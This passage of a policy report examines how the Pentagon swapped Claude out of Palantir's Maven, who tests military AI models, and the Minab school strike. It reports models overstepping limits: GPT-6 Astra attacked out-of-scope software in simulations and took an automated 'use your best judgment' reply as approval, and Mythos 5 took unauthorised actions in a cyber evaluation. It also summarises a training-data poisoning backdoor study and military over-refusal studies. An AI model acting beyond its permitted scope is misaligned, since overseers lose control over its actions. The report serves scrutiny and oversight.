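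Sankar's later remarks support Kahn's case. In an interview published on October 29, he said Palantir had been "stuck in the middle" of the dispute and had since put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). If swapping had already been easy in February, Palantir would have had less need for that work. The Reuters source's expectation that Palantir would rebuild parts of Maven also supports her case.

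However, Kahn based her argument on the length of the phase-out, which is weaker evidence than it looks. A guest on PBS predicted in late February that other developers would try to take over some of Anthropic's business in six to nine months, and the removal took a little over seven. Some of that time may have had nothing to do with software. The Pentagon did not announce agreements with the replacement companies until May, and a commander in the middle of a war might reasonably put off changing a system that worked. A former senior defense official told the BBC that there was concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools. Staff who doubted the replacements, or expected the courts to keep Claude in use, had a reason to delay even if the change was simple.

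Palantir's engineering records would show how difficult the change was. They should list how many workflows called Claude, how many needed only a new prompt, how many needed new code, and how many hours each took. If engineers changed most of them in a day or two and spent the remaining months waiting for contracts and approvals, Sankar's description would be more accurate. Months of rewriting and repeated test failures would support Kahn.

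Measuring the effect on operations requires different evidence. The department could give Claude and its replacement the same past cases, with the instructions adjusted for each, and compare their errors and refusals against the known answers. It could also compare how long analysts took to finish a brief before and after the change, how often they corrected the model, and whether they went back to doing some tasks by hand. That comparison would have to account for the war, because an analyst who had three times as many reports in March as in August would look faster in August with any model. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published such results. The closest is Michael's account of what users liked, which concerns preference and speed.

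### What the accredited platform made easier

Palantir's authorized environment could stay in place while the model inside it changed. Analysts kept their accounts, and Maven kept its connections to satellite images and other data. Assessors had already examined the environment's logins, logs and encryption, so a replacement model installed there could go through the shorter Assess Only procedure. If Anthropic had supplied the whole of Maven, the Pentagon would have had to replace the accounts, data connections and security systems too, during a war.

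The platform also made it practical to offer several models at once. Sankar said people who build applications choose the models they use, and the Pentagon's May release promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock." With two or three models installed, an office that loses one supplier can switch to another's model if someone has tested the office's workflows on both.

Palantir had advertised a choice of models in AIP for years, but Maven still came to depend on Claude. On March 12, Karp said that Palantir's products would "probably be integrated with other large language models." AIP already offered several, so he was perhaps thinking of the classified systems. Offering several models does not make a workflow portable if its engineers have written and tested it for only one.

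Accreditation did not help with that part of the work. The prompts, the mapping program's confidence threshold and the analysts' knowledge of where the model tends to go wrong are all specific to one model, and the security controls do not require anyone to measure them.

The software around a good model can also limit its usefulness. A US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, and blamed the platform more than its models. It could not connect to other programs or an email inbox, and the official could not build agents on it. The department had claimed in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there, so the official's experience may not have been typical.

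Meanwhile, the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir grew. In August the Pentagon gave the company up to $244 million in work without competitive bidding, and a memo ordered agencies to find uses for its software (Wakeman, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, 2026). The memo did not address the justifications that the rules require for such awards. Sankar told CBS that Palantir makes no AI models and that deploying them safely is its "entire business" (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). The Pentagon can now replace a model developer with less disruption than in February, but it relies more on Palantir to do so. Replacing Palantir would mean moving the accounts, data connections and safeguards that stayed in place when Claude was removed.

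## Who tests how the models behave, and what the tests have found

The developer tests a language model before releasing it. Two Pentagon offices and the military unit that uses the model may test it afterwards, and government institutes in the United States and Britain examine the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Rules require only some of this testing, and a Pentagon official can authorize a system without judging the model's answers. The public sees few test results from military use.

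### Who has to test and who chooses to

Developers largely decide what to test. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies how people could use Claude to do harm, has published evaluations of the company's models on intelligence and targeting skills. The team wanted to illustrate how far AI can take over work that used to need experienced analysts. A brigade would be more interested in how often Claude gets routine work wrong, which a test of the model's best performance doesn't measure.

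CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, writes much of the department's advice on testing. In late 2024 it published a generative AI toolkit that helps project teams choose tests and safeguards, but it is only guidance. CDAO also runs exercises. In one, which it reported in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on medical tasks, such as summarizing clinical notes, and recorded over 800 possible weaknesses and biases.

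The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the secretary of defense to form a team to assess AI models across the department. The team was due to be formed by June 2026 and has until June 2027 to produce a common framework that covers both performance and security. If the team finishes in June 2027, the framework will come more than two and a half years after Claude was added to Palantir's AIP.

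The director of operational test and evaluation oversees realistic trials of the department's major programs and reports on them to Congress. Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025. Even a fully staffed office could test a program such as Maven as a whole without reporting separately on the model inside it.

The strictest rules apply to weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to undergo realistic testing before they enter service. The directive applies to a missile that selects its own target, but generally not to a language model that drafts a list of targets for an officer to approve.

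Outside the Pentagon, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models with the developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. It also describes two security flaws that an assessor who examined only the software might have dismissed. CAISI found them in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, but at first believed that OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack that manipulated the model itself, and the combination worked about half the time.

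| Tester | What rules require | What it does by choice | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whatever tests the customer's contract specifies | Its own tests before release | Results the company decides to publish; Anthropic published none for Claude Gov |
| CDAO | Work on the common framework that Congress ordered | Toolkits and exercises | The toolkits and summaries of some exercises |
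| Operational test office | Oversight of realistic tests for major programs | Advice to other programs | Reports to Congress, partly classified |
| Military user | A decision to accept the risk; the department's AI security guide calls for performance tests without setting a pass mark | Trials with its own staff and documents | Very little |
| CAISI and UK AISI | The agreements that OpenAI describes are voluntary | Tests before and after release | Selected findings |

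The military user is best placed to test a model for its own work, but may have little time to do so. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for the department to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release.

### Refusals and the laws of war

Two 2026 studies measured how often models refuse military questions, with very different results. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions, choosing ones that soldiers would realistically ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't," and another language model sorted the matches into refusals, evasions and admissions of ignorance.

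Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 percent of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 4.2 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 39.2 percent. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7 percent, the most of any public model.

By contrast, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the 21 models tested refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions. The test consisted of 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. One question concerned an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer was that the attack could go ahead only if the expected harm was not excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit took feasible precautions.

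The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap. FitzGerald and colleagues looked for questions that would provoke refusals, while Johns and colleagues reviewed theirs to keep out violent content that might trigger a safety filter. Neither group estimated how often a model would refuse during an ordinary day at a headquarters.

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which benefits if general-purpose models look unsuitable for soldiers. But they reported an equally poor result for one of the company's own military models, which refused 96.7 percent of the questions. Their test recorded whether a model answered but didn't check whether the answer was right.

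Johns and colleagues did measure correctness. The best models scored 95.4 percent and the weakest 81.1 percent. Claude 3 Haiku scored 93.3 percent and the smallest Llama 3 model 88.7 percent. Amazon had gained approval in 2025 to run both on IL5 data. The researchers tested the models through ordinary commercial services, so a customer could use the scores as a starting point but would still have to test the installed copies.

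These scores are encouraging, but the task was easier than an officer's. Each question gave the model a short list of answers and usually made clear which rule was involved, whereas an officer reading a long plan has to notice that a rule applies. Language models drafted the questions, although people checked them against the source documents.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

Models can also behave differently under pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted each other's next move, and announced what they intended to do. They then chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and their actions did not have to match their announcements. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice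 with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 percent of the games. Payne counted the use of nuclear weapons separately.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7%, by its own choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14%, both times after a simulated accident |

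Even when they were losing, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and at most became less aggressive.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne warns that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they belonged to. Still, a tester who never set a deadline would have found GPT-5.2 quite restrained, and headquarters staff constantly work to deadlines.

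The study was small, and its task was unusual. The models played fictional leaders with assigned personalities, and no people played the same games for comparison. The results don't show how a model would summarize a report, but they could matter to a planner who asks for a list of options in a crisis. If the model left out every option that involved a concession, the planner might not notice.

### Planted behavior and unrequested actions

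Testers cannot try every phrase that might trigger a hidden behavior. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that planting such a behavior can take little material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

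About 250 such documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker might therefore need about as many documents for a large model as for a small one. The models behaved normally without the phrase, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers planted a harmless behavior in models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. An attacker would also have to get the documents into a developer's training data, and later safety training might remove a more dangerous behavior. But the study broadens the concern the government raised in court, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future Claude. An outsider could try to do the same to any company's model without the developer's knowledge.

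Models sometimes do harm that nobody planted or asked for. On September 28, 2026, UK AISI published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations of a security exercise, the model attacked software outside the permitted scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It still did so occasionally after UK AISI made the limits clearer in the instructions.

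The simulations involved no live systems, and UK AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block this activity. The model may also have detected that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. No source shows that the tested version is on a classified network. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT, without specifying which versions they had.

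OpenAI had reached a more favorable conclusion from its own tests. It wrote that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope and was better aligned, meaning that it behaved more as its developers intended. Both findings could be correct, because a model can improve across a broad range of tasks and still get worse in one situation. The disagreement gives customers a good reason to want a tester other than the developer.

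Unrequested attacks are a risk mainly when an organization lets a model act on its own, as the Pentagon envisioned in its 2025 agreements with four developers. A closed network would keep the model off the internet, but the model could still reach other systems inside the network that it has permission to use.

Human approval may not be a complete safeguard either, because a busy officer could easily tell a model to use its best judgment, and the model might take that as approval. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated.

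In August 2026, UK AISI reported similar trouble in its own testing. It reviewed 122 runs of a cyber evaluation and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, mostly in one sustained episode. Pentagon staff reportedly used Mythos models in 2026, but those reports contain no mention of similar actions there.

### Marking targets in pictures

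The tests closest to targeting came in November 2026 from Vals AI, an evaluation firm whose customers include parts of the US government. Vals showed models from eight companies simulated drone images of battlefields and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reported that the models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. OpenAI's models were among the best but also made mistakes, and Anthropic's did worst.

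In a second test, Vals used real satellite photographs of Minab, a city in southern Iran where a school stands beside a military compound. A missile had hit the school in February. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 percent of its responses, twice the rate of any other company's model, NDTV reported. OpenAI's three models never marked it when the researchers asked directly, but did so in 28 to 41 percent of responses when the task was presented as fiction.

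IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for Opus 5.5 in the fictional version, 72 percent. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*, a Romanian report on the study, Vals ran each version 32 times, so the two figures differ by a single response. With so few attempts, the true rate for the plain request could plausibly be between about half and about four-fifths. The test also covered only one school, and Opus 5.5 might do better or worse on another.

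Anthropic replied that the test measured Claude's image recognition, not its competence in a real operation. It also said that its rules clearly forbid the uses Vals had simulated and that it was adding safeguards. The first point is fair, because Vals tested public models and an analyst would normally have more information than a picture. But a model that cannot reliably recognize a school in a photograph could mislead an analyst whose other records are out of date.

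Vals also found that models' behavior changed greatly between versions. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of its responses to satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. The rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 percent to 13 percent. These figures mainly measure how readily the models marked targets rather than how often they were wrong, since some of the images contained real military targets. A unit that had tested only Opus 4.5 would have learned little about how Opus 5.5 behaves.

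In one drone simulation, Opus 5.5 identified four adults and two small children, and simulated explosives then hit them. The model eventually refused to continue and wrote, "I'm troubled that I didn't stop sooner." Critics of autonomous weapons would have wanted it to refuse before the first strike. A commander might be just as worried about a system that cooperates at first and then stops mid-operation. That was one of the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic.

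### What reporting on Minab has established

The missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Amnesty International reported 156 deaths, including 120 children, based on Iranian figures that nobody could independently verify. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. In November, the Pentagon said its investigation was still under way.

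Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing officials familiar with the investigation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* summarizes its findings. The school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown changes at the site for almost a decade, including walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of these changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

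According to that account, the investigators also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Stan's article on Palantir's response cites a Bloomberg report that some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had relied too heavily on AI. The officials' accounts are serious evidence of a problem with how people used the technology. But the Pentagon has not released the investigation, so outsiders cannot check how much weight the investigators gave each cause.

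The reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school, or what a language model contributed, if anything. Maven combines several kinds of software, so "AI-enabled systems" could refer to a program that recognizes objects in images, one that ranks targets, or Claude. The Decoder wrote that Claude, working inside Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that is correct, it does not show that the school was one of them.

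An earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), suggests that Claude was not responsible. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the compound had probably been on a target list the military had built up over decades, and that the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets. The report came out in March, six months before Bloomberg's account, and its sources may not have known everything the investigators later found. The two reports agree on the most important failure, the outdated record.

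If Claude did receive that record, it could have made the mistake worse even by summarizing the record accurately, because the summary would have described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can compare more satellite images than people can and could have found the school with an internet search. The Vals results suggest this is optimistic for at least one model, although Vals did not ask the models to compare old images with new ones. In addition, a model on a closed network could have found the school in Iranian business listings only if someone had copied the listings onto that network.

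### Whether human review is enough

Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI helps staff process large amounts of information quickly and that people keep final authority over what to attack and when. When CBS asked Palantir's Shyam Sankar about Minab, he made a similar point about Maven: "People jump immediately to something like AI picking the targets. That's not what's happening."

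On this view, a model doesn't have to be right every time, and a commander can treat it as one more of the unreliable sources that analysts have always worked with. The department tests it on realistic work before installing it, and trained people check its output. Albergotti describes substantial checks. Military lawyers examine the target list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can ask for a detailed computer comparison of satellite images.

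Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, disputes this. She argues that language models make things up because of how they work, and that they perform poorly in unfamiliar situations, which are common in war. Often the only difference between a tool that recommends a target and an autonomous weapon is the person who approves the recommendation, and that person is prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too readily. Khlaaf concludes that if Anthropic considers Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, it should also consider Claude too unreliable to advise on targets.

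Dorsey (2026), who teaches international law at Utrecht University, argues in *Testing the Limits* that the companies' red lines set a very low bar. By focusing on weapons that act without people, they draw attention away from the tools that already help select, prioritize and validate targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has much the same gap.

Khlaaf is right that a person's approval alone does not make a tool safe, but her conclusion depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch. Reviewers with an hour and independent sources may catch most of them, which would make advice from an unreliable model much less dangerous than a weapon the same model controls, but reviewers who have a few seconds and see only the model's own summary add very little protection.

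Speed therefore matters a lot, and Sankar's own figures are worrying. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, that cuts the work per strike from about four hours to about 14 seconds. These figures cover only planning, and lawyers and other reviewers may spend much longer on each target. But if planning becomes hundreds of times faster and the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers will have to hurry or leave strikes waiting.

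JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test* cites reports that Israeli soldiers in Gaza sometimes had only 20 seconds to approve a target. It argues that human control can become nominal when the operator lacks the time or critical judgment to evaluate a recommendation. Time alone is not enough. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the Minab site several times over the years, and nobody corrected the database.

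That history counts partly in favor of AI. If Albergotti's sources are right, human analysts missed the school with little involvement from a model. A program that compared old and new images might have flagged the playground. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reported. These changes could prevent a similar mistake, but they could also encourage reviewers to assume that the software has checked everything.

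Central Command could measure this by giving its reviewers old target files mixed with a few that list a clinic or a school under an outdated military label. It could show a model's recommendation to only some of the reviewers, and give some ten minutes per file and others one. If reviewers caught nearly all the planted errors at wartime speed, even when shown a confident recommendation, Khlaaf's argument would be much weaker.
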